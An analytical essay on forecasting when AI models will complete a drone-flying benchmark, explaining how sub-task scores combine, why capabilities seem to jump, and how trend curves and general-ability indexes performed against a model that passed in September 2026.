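The reply was that evaluations are indeed dual-use, but that it is probably "better to know than to stick your head in the sand", and that measuring an ability is the first step towards any defence against it. It also described loss of control, in which AI systems act in ways that people cannot stop or correct, as a bigger worry than misuse, and said this made the comparison between Chinese and American models less important.

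That last point doesn't really answer the objection. A race would also worry someone concerned about loss of control, since hurried developers have less time to make their systems safe. A better answer might have been that Drone-Bench showed little about who was ahead. All fifteen models came from American companies, so the results contained no comparison that could alarm or encourage anyone in China. Testing a Chinese model would make the benchmark more informative, but it would also make the reader's worry more realistic.

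Similar arguments about benchmarks in general had already come up in *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV*, a forum discussion from February 2026 (EV stands for expected value). One participant thought that only an obvious change in what AI could do, or an incident that affected the general public, would alarm people, and that no test result ever would. The participant thought benchmarks were more likely to speed up development slightly, by giving companies a target to compete over, better tools for measuring their progress and a way to attract investment. According to another comment, when a benchmark reveals a new danger, safety researchers usually raise concerns and the people with power continue to ignore them.

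For Drone-Bench, the worry about giving companies a better tool is weaker than usual, at least for Anthropic, which could not run the test on its unfinished models. It could still build an imitation, because the five sub-tasks are public. The worry about competition is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic announced its own model as the best performer. However, the robot-dog results suggest that models get better at operating machines as a by-product of general training. If so, models would learn to fly drones at about the same time without any benchmark, and the benchmark would mostly help people anticipate it.

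The case for publishing then depends on whether anybody uses the warning. Anthropic wants technology developers, civil society and governments to agree on norms and rules for such systems, and a government would have little reason to start if it didn't know how close models were. The sceptics in the February discussion would reply that governments wouldn't start even if they knew. A more modest use is forecasting. A reader commenting on the announcement mentioned *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of AI development that includes predictions about robotics, and suggested that Drone-Bench might help people understand AI's abilities in robotics. Forecasters need the scores, the dates and a description of what the models had to do, and Andon Labs could keep everything else private.

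## How do scores on the parts relate to the whole job?

A forecaster with five sub-task scores still has to use them to estimate the chance of completing the whole job. How the parts combine determines whether the scores give the early warning that Anthropic expects.

### Multiplying the parts

Suppose a job has five parts, all of them necessary, and a robot succeeds at each part 80 percent of the time. In 100 attempts it gets through the first part about 80 times. It gets through the second in about 80 percent of those, which leaves 64, and after the fifth part about 33 attempts are still going. This is the product rule. If the parts are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another, then

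P(whole job) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

where each p is the chance of succeeding at one part.

| Success rate on each of the five parts | Success rate on the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% |

As scores on the parts rise from 50 to 90 percent in steps of ten points, the score on the whole job rises by more each time, gaining about 5, 9, 16 and then 26 points.

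Someone who watches only demonstrations will see an even sharper change, because a low success rate is hard to tell from zero. At a 3 percent success rate, a team that films twenty attempts has a better than even chance of seeing them all fail. If the robot succeeded more often than not a few model releases later, the team would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although every part had been improving at a steady pace.

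### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers had already argued about this formula for language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped well above chance at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

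In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered another explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The arithmetic tests gave credit only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets all L digits of an answer right with probability of about p to the power L. This is the product rule with digits in place of sub-tasks. The digits aren't independent, as they note in a footnote, but the predicted curves looked much like the published ones.

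Schaeffer and his co-authors then scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden jump became a smooth improvement. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score, which the earlier tests had been too short to show. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

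Wei and colleagues had already suggested that scoring only the final answer might make many small gains look like a sudden one. They considered this explanation incomplete, partly because it doesn't show why the intermediate steps should suddenly improve.

Later work gave some support to the claim that abilities can appear suddenly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong marks on two sets of exam questions with continuous scores, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer. The turning point remained, and came when the model's training loss (its average error at predicting text) fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, so changing the scoring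 rule would not make that ability appear gradually. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested.

A forecaster needs to know whether the parts themselves improve gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey critical of the mirage argument, gives the hypothetical example of four successively larger models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. If Reconstruct, the mapping sub-task in Drone-Bench, had improved like that, dividing the job would not have prevented the surprise, because the mapping score and the score on the whole job would have jumped together.

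### When one part holds up the rest

The parts of a real job are rarely equally hard. Suppose a model succeeds 95 percent of the time at each of four parts and 10 percent of the time at the fifth. By the product rule, it completes the whole job about 8 percent of the time. The fifth part is the *bottleneck*, the sub-task whose failure keeps the whole job from succeeding. Perfecting the other four parts would raise the success rate for the whole job to only 10 percent, while raising the bottleneck alone to 90 percent would bring it to about 73 percent.

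Anthropic believes Fable 5 was in this situation when it flew the drone into a wall. If so, forecasting the whole job mostly means forecasting Reconstruct. The arithmetic gives the size of the jump, but its date depends entirely on how fast models get better at making maps.

The product rule assumes that the parts are independent, but the parts of a drone flight probably are not. Poor light could spoil both the drone's estimate of its position and its recognition of a face. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works through an extreme case in which two steps share one hidden cause. For the drone, suppose both parts work on bright days and fail on dark ones, and half of all days are bright. Each part scores 50 percent, so the product rule gives 25 percent for the whole job. The true figure is 50 percent, because the parts always fail together.

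Failures can also avoid each other. Strong light might help with one part and hurt another, so that something goes wrong on nearly every day but rarely two things at once. Without knowing how the failures overlap, a forecaster can still set limits:

- The whole job can't succeed more often than its weakest part.
- It can't fail more often than the failure rates of all the parts added together.

If a job has five parts and each succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole job could succeed anywhere from 50 to 90 percent of the time. It succeeds 50 percent of the time if the failures never coincide, because the five 10 percent failure rates add up, and 90 percent of the time if they always coincide. The product rule gives 59 percent, which is one value in that range. At 80 percent per part, the range is 0 to 80 percent, so we can conclude very little from the scores alone. At 99 percent per part,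 the range is 95 to 99 percent.

The bottleneck argument holds up well under these limits. With four parts at 95 percent and one at 10, the whole job succeeds at most 10 percent of the time. Once the weak part reaches 90 percent, the whole job succeeds between 70 and 90 percent of the time, however the failures overlap. A forecaster can therefore expect a large jump when the weak part improves without assuming that the parts fail independently, but the 95 percent scores must be real success rates and must stay at 95 percent once the parts are connected.

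### A percentage of a baseline is not a probability

Drone-Bench's scores are percentages of the baseline, not success rates, so the product rule doesn't apply to them. Multiplying Fable 5's best scores, with each pass counted as 1, gives 0.47, but that doesn't mean the drone would get through the office on about half its flights.

Even when the underlying score is a success rate, a model that reaches 100 percent of the baseline can succeed well under 100 percent of the time. In the tea-making example, the person steering the robot poured without spilling in 18 of 20 attempts, so a model that matches the baseline still spills one time in ten. If a job had five parts, each with a 90 percent baseline, a model could match the baseline on all five and still complete the job only 59 percent of the time.

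Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing models with the Andon Labs team instead of calculating a probability. That is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show how often the team's software would succeed over, say, fifty flights. Comparing scores also means treating two programs with the same score as interchangeable. The team could adjust its five programs to each other, for example by leaving more space around obstacles if it knew its position estimates were slightly off. Five programs that each match the team's on a separate test may not work together as well.

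The usual remedy is to measure how the score on a part translates into success on the whole job. This can be difficult, as researchers found in the dispute over sudden abilities. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a task in which models unscramble words, the partial-credit score recommended by Schaeffer and his co-authors was not closely correlated with the share of words that models got completely right. A second partial-credit score did no better, and the paper concludes that even a precise forecast of that score would give too noisy a forecast of complete answers to be useful.

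A smooth trend in the Reconstruct score could have the same weakness. The score might rise from 47 to 80 percent of the baseline without getting a drone through one more doorway, or a small improvement in the right place might be enough to get it through. Andon Labs could test this in simulation by giving the same navigation software maps of different quality and recording how often the drone reaches the next room. The results would show which mapping score forecasters should wait for.

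### Clean inputs and prepared starting points

The product rule has an exact version that doesn't require the parts to be independent. The chance of completing the job is the chance of completing the first part, times the chance of completing the second *given that the first has been done*, and so on. The second probability has to be measured under the conditions the model will meet in the whole job, including any errors left over from the first part. If evaluators give the model a correct map instead, they are measuring its performance on an easier task.

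Suppose a model makes an acceptable map 90 percent of the time and scores 95 percent on each of the other four parts when it gets correct inputs. Multiplying the five scores gives an estimated success rate of 73 percent for the whole job. But an acceptable map can still contain small errors. If these errors reduce Localize and Navigate from 95 to 60 percent each, the whole job succeeds only 29 percent of the time, even though the separate test scores stay the same.

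Errors don't always grow as they pass from one part to the next. Navigate can correct small mistakes in the drone's movements by calling Localize again. But this doesn't fix a wrong wall on the map, because every later position and route is based on the same map. Anthropic attributes Fable 5's crash to errors of this kind.

Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) used prepared starting points for a different reason in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. They wanted to estimate the chance that an AI agent could complete long tasks at which it almost always failed. If an agent completes a task once in a thousand attempts, evaluators need about a thousand runs, on average, to see one success. But if the same task has four steps and the agent succeeds at each about 18 percent of the time, they can see a success at every step within a handful of runs per step. The researchers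 therefore divided each task into ordered milestones, started the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, ran it ten times from there, and combined the results.

The method can support a strong claim with very little data. In a task called "Implement paper", two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of the four milestones. From these forty failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated that the chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues recount. Forty failed attempts at the whole task would have supported a limit of only about one in eleven, at the same 97.5 percent level. The lower limit comes from multiplying probabilities across the milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that if the parts can depend on each other in any way, testing them separately gives no better limit than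 testing the whole.

They also show that the risk depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Under their assumptions, the same forty failures are enough to keep the chance of completing the task below 1 percent for 169 attempts at individual steps if each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) compared the method's estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks that the agent sometimes completed. The tasks involved running code and solving logic and maths questions. The researchers ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times, mostly with GPT-4o. When a run counted as a success only if the agent gave the right answer at every milestone in the right order, the true success rate fell outside the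 estimated range for just one task. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the range for seven of the ten, and the estimates were consistently too low.

The estimates were too low because agents found other ways to reach the answer, even though Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks in which each step depended on the one before. They expect the problem to be worse in complex work such as debugging a large program, where several different bugs might be a sensible place to start.

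This result doesn't show that clean inputs are harmless, because the comparison largely avoided unrealistically good starting points. Højmark and colleagues started each milestone from states that the model itself had reached in earlier successful runs, whereas Phuong and colleagues used solutions written by people. In a test with both problems, clean inputs make the estimate too high while the other problem makes it too low, and nobody can tell from the part scores which error is larger.

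### A part that nobody listed

A list of parts can also leave something out. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) gives a clear example. Its benchmark, DroneCATS, tests how well nine models directly control a simulated drone. The model sees one camera picture at a time and chooses whether to fly towards a point, turn, stop to think, or declare that it has arrived. An episode succeeds only if the model declares arrival while the drone is within five metres of the target and the target is in view.

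In the simplest type of task, the target stands still and is visible from the start. Each model flew twenty episodes of this type, and the results from five models show the range.

| Model | Came within five metres | Succeeded | Distance at declaration, as a share of the starting distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 65% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 60% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90% | 35% | 0.63 |
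| Qwen3.5-2B | 30% | 0% | 1.28 |
| Cosmos3-Edge-2B | 25% | 0% | Never declared |

Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with downloadable weights, reached the target zone more often than any other model, but it succeeded in only 35 percent of episodes because it misjudged when it had arrived. On average, it signaled arrival with 63 percent of the starting distance remaining. The even smaller Qwen3.5-2B tended to signal arrival when it was farther from the target than at the start.

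Qwen3.5-9B came within range of the target in 18 of 20 episodes but succeeded in only 7. Anyone who had divided the job into recognising the target and flying to it would have wrongly ranked this model first and expected it to succeed about 90 percent of the time. Twenty episodes is a small sample, and Park and colleagues calculate that a typical success rate could vary by around ten points through chance alone, but the difference here is much larger. The model also came within range more often than it succeeded in the other three types of task, in which the target moved, started out of view, or both.

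Earlier drone systems didn't require the model to judge when it had arrived. They ended a flight when the drone came within a set distance of the target, and the model never saw that distance. Park and colleagues argue that only a benchmark can rely on such a measurement, since the true distance would be unknown in real use. An engineer could add a separate program to detect arrival, and Qwen3.5-9B might then do very well. But someone would have to build and test that program, so detecting arrival would still be a part of the job that needed a score.

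A bigger job can also have more parts. When Park and colleagues had a single model control four drones, it had to keep four camera views separate. On the steps where Qwen3.5-9B sent all four drones forward, it chose the same point in every picture 70 percent of the time. GPT-5's success rate fell from 60 percent of episodes with one drone to 20 percent with four, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 65 to 80 percent. The two sets of episodes weren't closely matched, because the four-drone version also included several look-alike targets. Still, the one-drone scores would have been a poor guide to which models could control four drones.

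Drone-Bench's list may be missing at least one step, because none of its five sub-tasks, as Anthropic describes them, includes deciding that the person isn't in this room and that the drone should try another. The best evidence that the list is nearly complete is that the Andon Labs team combined its five programs and the drone did the whole job. But somebody had to connect those programs, and none of the five scores measures that work.

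### Skipping steps

A list of parts can also include some that the job doesn't need. The reader who called Drone-Bench overstructured suspected that the map was one of these. Andon Labs replied that direct control had been too slow and that models did it badly.

If the reader is right, the bottleneck arithmetic can be badly wrong. Suppose the planned route through all five parts works 8 percent of the time because of bad maps, but a program that needs no map would work 30 percent of the time. A coding agent that wrote that program would do the job nearly four times as often as the part scores imply. This is more than a theoretical worry, since Højmark and colleagues' agents found other routes even through tasks chosen for their fixed order.

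DroneCATS provides some evidence on Andon Labs' reply, because its models fly without a map. Gemini 3.7 Flash tracked a moving target in 80 percent of episodes, so the best models no longer do badly at every task of this kind. But the best model found a stationary target that began out of view in only 40 percent of episodes. The moving targets also went no faster than 0.3 metres per second, a fraction of walking pace, so the objection about speed still applies to direct control.

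Forecasters can catch both missing and unnecessary parts by running the whole job many times in simulation, judging only the final result, and comparing the success rate with the product of the parts' success rates. If the product is 59 percent but the whole job succeeds only 30 percent of the time, errors are probably passing between the parts or the list is missing something. If the whole job succeeds 80 percent of the time, the model has probably found another route, or the parts tend to fail together. Højmark and colleagues made this comparison for their ten tasks. Anthropic reports simulated scores for the five sub-tasks and a real flight for the whole job, but no simulated runs of the whole job to connect the two.

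## How is a trend turned into a forecast, and did the drone forecast hold?

If mapping was the bottleneck in Drone-Bench, when a model would complete the whole flight depended mainly on how fast the Reconstruct score was rising. By July 2026 Andon Labs had scores for fifteen models, enough to extend a trend curve, but Anthropic's forecast gave no date. About two months later a model from OpenAI beat the baseline on all five sub-tasks, so we can check what the usual methods would have predicted.

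### From scores to a curve

A forecaster begins by plotting each model's score against its release date, because the test date would be misleading. Andon Labs ran GPT-4o on a benchmark it introduced in 2026, but the result shows what AI could do in May 2024, when GPT-4o came out. Andon Labs drew the whole curve after the fact by testing old models. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026), a news report for the journal Le Grand Continent, gives the impression that Andon Labs had been running these tests since May 2024.

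The newest point should also be dated by the model's release. Fable 5's drone results came out in July, but its score on another Andon Labs test was already public on 9 June, so its 47 percent on Reconstruct belongs in June at the latest.

The forecaster then keeps only the frontier scores, because the aim is to predict when any model will manage the job. This throws away most of the data, and it makes luck look like progress. Suppose fifteen models were equally good and differed only by chance. The first would set a record, the second would have a one in two chance of beating it, the third a one in three chance, and so on. The expected number of records is

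1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/15 ≈ 3.3

If the best score rises only three times in fifteen releases, it is poor evidence of a trend. Drone-Bench provides better evidence because newer models generally got further on every sub-task, but a curve fitted to the record scores may still rest on only a few points. Models that set no record are also useful because they show how much scores vary from one release to the next.

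Each sub-task needs its own curve. If we count each of Fable 5's four passes as 100 percent, its average over the five sub-tasks is 89 percent, which makes the job look almost finished. A forecaster who plotted only the average could easily overlook the one sub-task that Fable 5 had not passed, and without it the drone could not get into the next room.

The simplest curve is a straight line, which assumes that the score gains the same number of points every month. The usual alternative is an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a ceiling:

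score(t) = c / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here c is the ceiling, k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. An S-curve is more realistic than a straight line for a test with a maximum score, but the forecaster has to estimate or assume three numbers instead of two.

A straight line fitted to test scores can underestimate progress once models reach the maximum score. Suppose six models, released at regular intervals, score 40, 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100 on a test with a maximum of 100 points. The first four scores rise by 20 points each time, but the best-fitting line through all six rises by only about 13 points per release. Progress seems to have slowed because the test can't record scores above 100. The forecaster should leave out the repeated 100s or find a harder test.

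Scores at the bottom of a scale can also hide differences between models. Andon Labs' floor-plan test, Blueprint-Bench 2, lists 34 models, and five of them score exactly zero. Epoch AI explains in its description of the test that any agent that does no better than random gets a published score of zero. Two models with a zero may have performed quite differently, so a forecaster should use the underlying scores, which Epoch AI keeps in its data files.

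### What the curves would have predicted

The table applies these methods to Reconstruct. Every row uses the 47 percent score that Anthropic reported for Fable 5, dated to early June 2026. The earlier scores are assumptions, chosen to show how much the forecast depends on them.

| Curve | Assumed earlier score | Date of reaching the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0% in May 2024 | October 2028 |
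| Straight line | 20% in May 2024 | July 2030 |
| Straight line | 0% until August 2025 | May 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | 1% in May 2024 | Never, but 90% in July 2027 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 150% | 1% in May 2024 | March 2027 |

In the first row, the score gains 47 points in 25 months, or just under two points a month. At that rate, it would take another 28 months to gain the remaining 53. Using the July publication date for Fable 5 would move the result to December 2028. A starting score of zero for GPT-4o gives the earliest date, because any higher score would make the line flatter. No straight line between these two models could therefore reach the baseline before late 2028.

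The forecast in the third row excludes the first fifteen months of data and reaches the baseline almost a year and a half sooner. Excluding them might be reasonable if early models scored zero, because a zero doesn't show how close a model was to scoring. But a forecaster who can choose where the trend line starts can produce a wide range of dates from the same scores.

The S-curve forecasts depend heavily on the ceiling. A curve that levels off at 100 percent of the baseline never quite reaches it. But the baseline is what one team achieved, and models can do better, as Fable 5's software did when it followed a person on the real drone. If the ceiling is raised to 150 percent, the curve reaches 100 percent in March 2027, but the July scores don't show whether 150 percent is the right ceiling.

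S-curve forecasts are also very sensitive to scores near zero. With a ceiling of 100 percent, the curve would reach 90 percent in February 2027 if a model scored 0.1 percent in May 2024, but in February 2028 if it scored 5 percent. The same change would move the straight line's date for 90 percent by less than three months. A five-point difference is easily within the noise of a test that evaluators run ten times, so an S-curve fitted to a few early failures can give a precise date that means very little.

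OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the model that passed, on 3 September 2026. Every forecast in the table was too late, the best by about six months and the simplest by two years. The record rose from 47 percent to the baseline in under three months, or about 19 points a month, which is ten times as fast as the trend in the table's first row.

### How uncertain was the date?

People often judge a trend by R², the share of the variation in the scores that the fitted line accounts for. Andon Labs' straight-line fit to the record scores on Blueprint-Bench 2 has an R² of 0.85. Record scores never fall, so almost any rising line will fit them fairly well, and R² doesn't measure how close the next model will come to the line. A better check is to fit the line without the latest models and see how far off it is for them. With only a few record-setting models, a forecaster can do this only a few times.

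It may have been better not to use a smooth curve for Drone-Bench, because the frontier score stays flat until a company releases a better model and then rises in one step. The fifteen models Andon Labs tested came out over about 26 months, roughly one every two months, and at that pace about three more would follow by the end of 2026. If each had a 20 percent chance of passing Reconstruct, the chance that at least one would pass would be 49 percent (one minus 0.8 cubed). It would be 27 percent if each had a 10 percent chance, and 78 percent if each had a 40 percent chance.

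Choosing that percentage is the hard part. Reconstruct's record had risen by at most 47 points over all fifteen models, so no single release could have raised it by more than that. Passing the baseline in one step required a rise of 53 points. A forecaster who allowed only for steps like the earlier ones would have ruled out the next record-setting model passing the baseline. Allowing for larger steps would have meant relying mostly on judgement, but the forecaster could then have given a range that included September 2026.

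### What the July forecast got right

On 21 September Bloj reported that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass Drone-Bench. It beat the baseline, an AI-assisted human operator, in at least one attempt at each of the five sub-tasks. Andon Labs also showed it flying the whole job. These results don't establish how often it could succeed again.

In July, Anthropic predicted that the whole job would "suddenly be within reach" once a model could make an accurate map. The prediction held, because the first model to pass Reconstruct, the mapping sub-task, was also the first to complete the flight, and the other four sub-tasks kept working once the drone had a good map. Readers could already see from the sub-task scores that mapping was the part that had to improve.

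The map may not have been the only thing missing. GPT-6 Astra wrote all five programs, so it may also have been better than Fable 5 at finding the drone's position and planning routes. Finding out whether the map was enough would still require flying Fable 5's navigation software with a good map.

Anthropic also argued that dividing the job reveals gradual progress where there seems to be a jump. That was true of four of the sub-tasks, but progress on the fifth, the bottleneck, jumped. The jump was still a surprise, even though dividing the job had shown which sub-task it would come from.

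The July forecast had no date, so it would have been just as correct if mapping had taken until 2029. It described what would follow a certain event but gave no probability that the event would happen soon. A reader in July could not have worked out whether governments had two months or two years to agree on rules for such drones.

Forecasts that state a probability can be graded with a common measure called the Brier score, but Anthropic's statement can't because it contains no probability. The score is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so 0 is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. A forecaster who trusted the straight line to 2028 might have given a 2 percent chance that a model would pass all five sub-tasks by the end of 2026, for a score of 0.96. Someone who considered it a coin toss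 would have scored 0.25. One event is far too few to rank forecasters, but a series of such forecasts would show whether a method predicts dates well.

### Would an index of general ability have done better?

Another way to predict the task score is to first predict how models' general ability will rise, then use past results to convert that ability into a score on the task. This is useful when a task has only fifteen results, because a measure of general ability can draw on many benchmarks and many more models. It also suits physical tasks if general progress drives improvement on them. This may have happened with the robot dog, which Claude learned to program without any concerted effort by Anthropic to improve it at robotics.

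The Epoch Capabilities Index is one such measure. Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, on the assumption that scores on each benchmark follow an S-curve as ability increases:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's index value, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise when *C* is near *D*. A model scores 50 percent when *C* equals *D*.

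Suppose a model with an index value of 140 pours tea cleanly in 30 percent of attempts and one at 150 does so in 70 percent. These two results determine the curve, which reaches the 90 percent baseline at an index value of about 158. According to a September 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, the best index value had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If the best model today is at 150, a model at 158 should arrive in about seven months.

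Both steps can go wrong. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported a record value of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. The five-point rise took a little over two months, about half the time expected from the trend. At that pace, the wait in the tea example would shorten from seven months to between three and four.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested both kinds of forecast against past results from 38 models. One kind predicts a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or computing power, and the other first predicts a measure of general ability and then uses it to predict the score. They used a two-step method to forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. Their measure of ability was a rating based on people's votes between pairs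 of answers. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026 the best agents would score 87 percent and agents with only simple supporting software would score 54 percent. In November 2025 Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecast for the best agents was therefore somewhat too high, though the researchers had warned that it might be too cautious. It was still fairly close for a prediction made almost a year ahead.

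That is encouraging, but SWE-bench Verified was easier to forecast than Reconstruct because many models had already attempted it and companies were competing to raise the score. Reconstruct had fifteen results from three developers, and the required score was more than twice the best so far, so the second step would have meant extending the conversion curve well beyond the data.

A high index value also doesn't guarantee success at a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. The index can still be a good measure of ability, but without results from the task itself, a forecaster can't estimate D, the task's difficulty.

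Two models with the same general ability can have different strengths, which is the larger difficulty for the drone forecast. On Blueprint-Bench 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.145, while the older Opus 4.7 scored 0.245.

GPT-6 Astra seems to have been unusual in the opposite direction. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes a jump in spatial reasoning. At the release, OpenAI showed 3D models that GPT-6 Astra had made, including a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. The following week an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams calls the result after five iterations astonishingly good. Selected examples like these can't show how reliable a model is, but building a 3D model of an object is much closer to building one of an office than most of what a general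 index measures. The examples were public about two and a half weeks before Bloj's report on Drone-Bench.

The same model made an even larger leap on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI system has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. Claude Opus 4.6 had led an earlier ranking with 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard supporting software, which lets a model carry forward notes it has chosen to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with different software that preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long sessions. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, called the result a step-function change, and nobody could have predicted a score close to it by extrapolating from 0.50 percent.

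This makes the jump on Reconstruct look less peculiar to drones, and it suggests that forecasters should allow for a few very large steps among many small ones. The same model's two scores also differ by 37 points. If evaluators change the supporting software between models, part of the apparent trend comes from the software. A plot of scores against release dates should therefore state which supporting software each model used.

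### Did floor plans give an earlier warning?

A forecaster might do better with an index of the specific ability the bottleneck requires. Andon Labs already had a candidate in *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), which came out in September 2025, ten months before Project Pilot. It found that most AI models did no better than random at turning photographs of an apartment into a floor plan, while people did far better. Agents that could revise their floor plans had no real advantage over models that drew one in a single attempt.

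That warning was useful because anyone planning a drone test in late 2025 could have guessed from it that mapping an office would be harder for models than recognising a face.

The second version, Blueprint-Bench 2, gives some idea of how fast the weakness was disappearing. By June 2026 Fable 5 had scored 0.386, about two thirds of the human score of 0.586. If we assume that the best score was zero in September 2025, a straight line between the two scores rises about 0.045 a month and reaches the human score in late October 2026. That forecast for Reconstruct would have been about seven weeks late, compared with two years for the line from GPT-4o.

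The comparison overstates the advantage of forecasting from floor plans, though. Part of the improvement comes from starting the line in autumn 2025, since a similar choice for Reconstruct itself brought its date forward to May 2027. Andon Labs had also changed the test between the two versions. In the second, all participants are agents and keep notes from one apartment to the next, which may explain some of the apparent gain. And in June nobody had a good reason to think that a model would pass Reconstruct when it drew floor plans as well as people do. GPT-6 Astra passed with a floor-plan score of 0.497, about 85 percent of the human score, so the true threshold was lower than that forecast assumed.

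The human score is a rough target because Andon Labs measured it on only 12 of the 50 apartments. A few unusually easy or hard ones could have changed it noticeably, so Gemini 4 Carbon's exact tie with people is less significant than it looks.

Andon Labs fitted the trend line it now publishes, which rises by 0.04 a month, to the record scores available later in 2026. Those include scores from models released after the July forecast, so the line can't count as a prediction of them. Starting from Fable 5's score in June, the line would reach the human score in November, and a Gemini model did reach it before the end of the year.

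Between Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the floor-plan score rose from 0.386 to 0.497 in just under three months, or about 0.04 a month, which matches the average pace. On Reconstruct, the same two models scored more than 50 points apart, on opposite sides of the baseline. A forecaster who watched only the floor-plan scores would have seen an ordinary new model in September and no sign of a breakthrough in mapping.

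Andon Labs' scoring of the plans may explain some of this. Half of the score depends on the overlap between the doorways an agent draws and the real ones. Suppose an apartment has four doorways, leading from the hall to the kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, and from the kitchen to the living room. The agent draws the doorways from the hall to the kitchen and the bedroom, but misses the other two and adds a false one from the hall to the living room. Of the five different doorways across the two plans, two appear in both, so the overlap is two fifths, or 0.4. The number of doors in each room counts for another 20 percent, and the remaining 30 percent covers the number of rooms, the total number of doors, how densely the rooms connect, and orientation.

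None of these captures room size, even though the agents have to draw the rooms' relative sizes. The scoring also ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror image of the correct plan gets full marks. A drone with a mirrored map would turn left into a wall when the door was on the right. A model could therefore become much better at the measurements a drone needs while its floor-plan score rose only slightly.

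Another possible explanation is that Drone-Bench requires the model to write mapping software, so a small improvement in spatial reasoning, combined with better programming, might be enough to turn a useless map into a good one. The floor-plan score would reflect only the improvement in spatial reasoning. Andon Labs runs both tests and could plot Reconstruct scores against floor-plan scores for the models that took both. If Reconstruct scores stayed low until the floor-plan score passed about 0.4 and then rose steeply, the floor-plan score would have been a good early warning, though nobody yet knew how to interpret it. If the plot showed no pattern, the September 2025 result would have been right about mapping mostly by luck.

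## How far is one success from dependable performance?

GPT-6 Astra passed Drone-Bench by beating the baseline in at least one attempt at each sub-task. Someone who wants to fly a drone every day also needs to know how the other attempts went. A model's *best run* is its highest score over several attempts, and its *average run* is its mean score over those attempts.

Across ten simulated runs in July 2026, the best run passed four of the five sub-tasks, but Fable 5's average run passed only three. Anthropic reported that average runs trailed best runs by about six months. Fable 5's average performance in July roughly matched the best runs of earlier models at the beginning of the year.

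### What ten runs can show

A model that passes one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of passing at least once in ten runs (one minus 0.9 to the tenth power), so it will usually look successful if evaluators count only the best of ten runs. The table repeats the calculation for other pass rates.

| True pass rate | Chance of at least one pass in ten runs |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 40% |
| 10% | 65% |
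| 20% | 89% |
| 50% | 99.9% |

One pass in ten runs proves that the model can write a working program, but it might do so 5 percent or 95 percent of the time.

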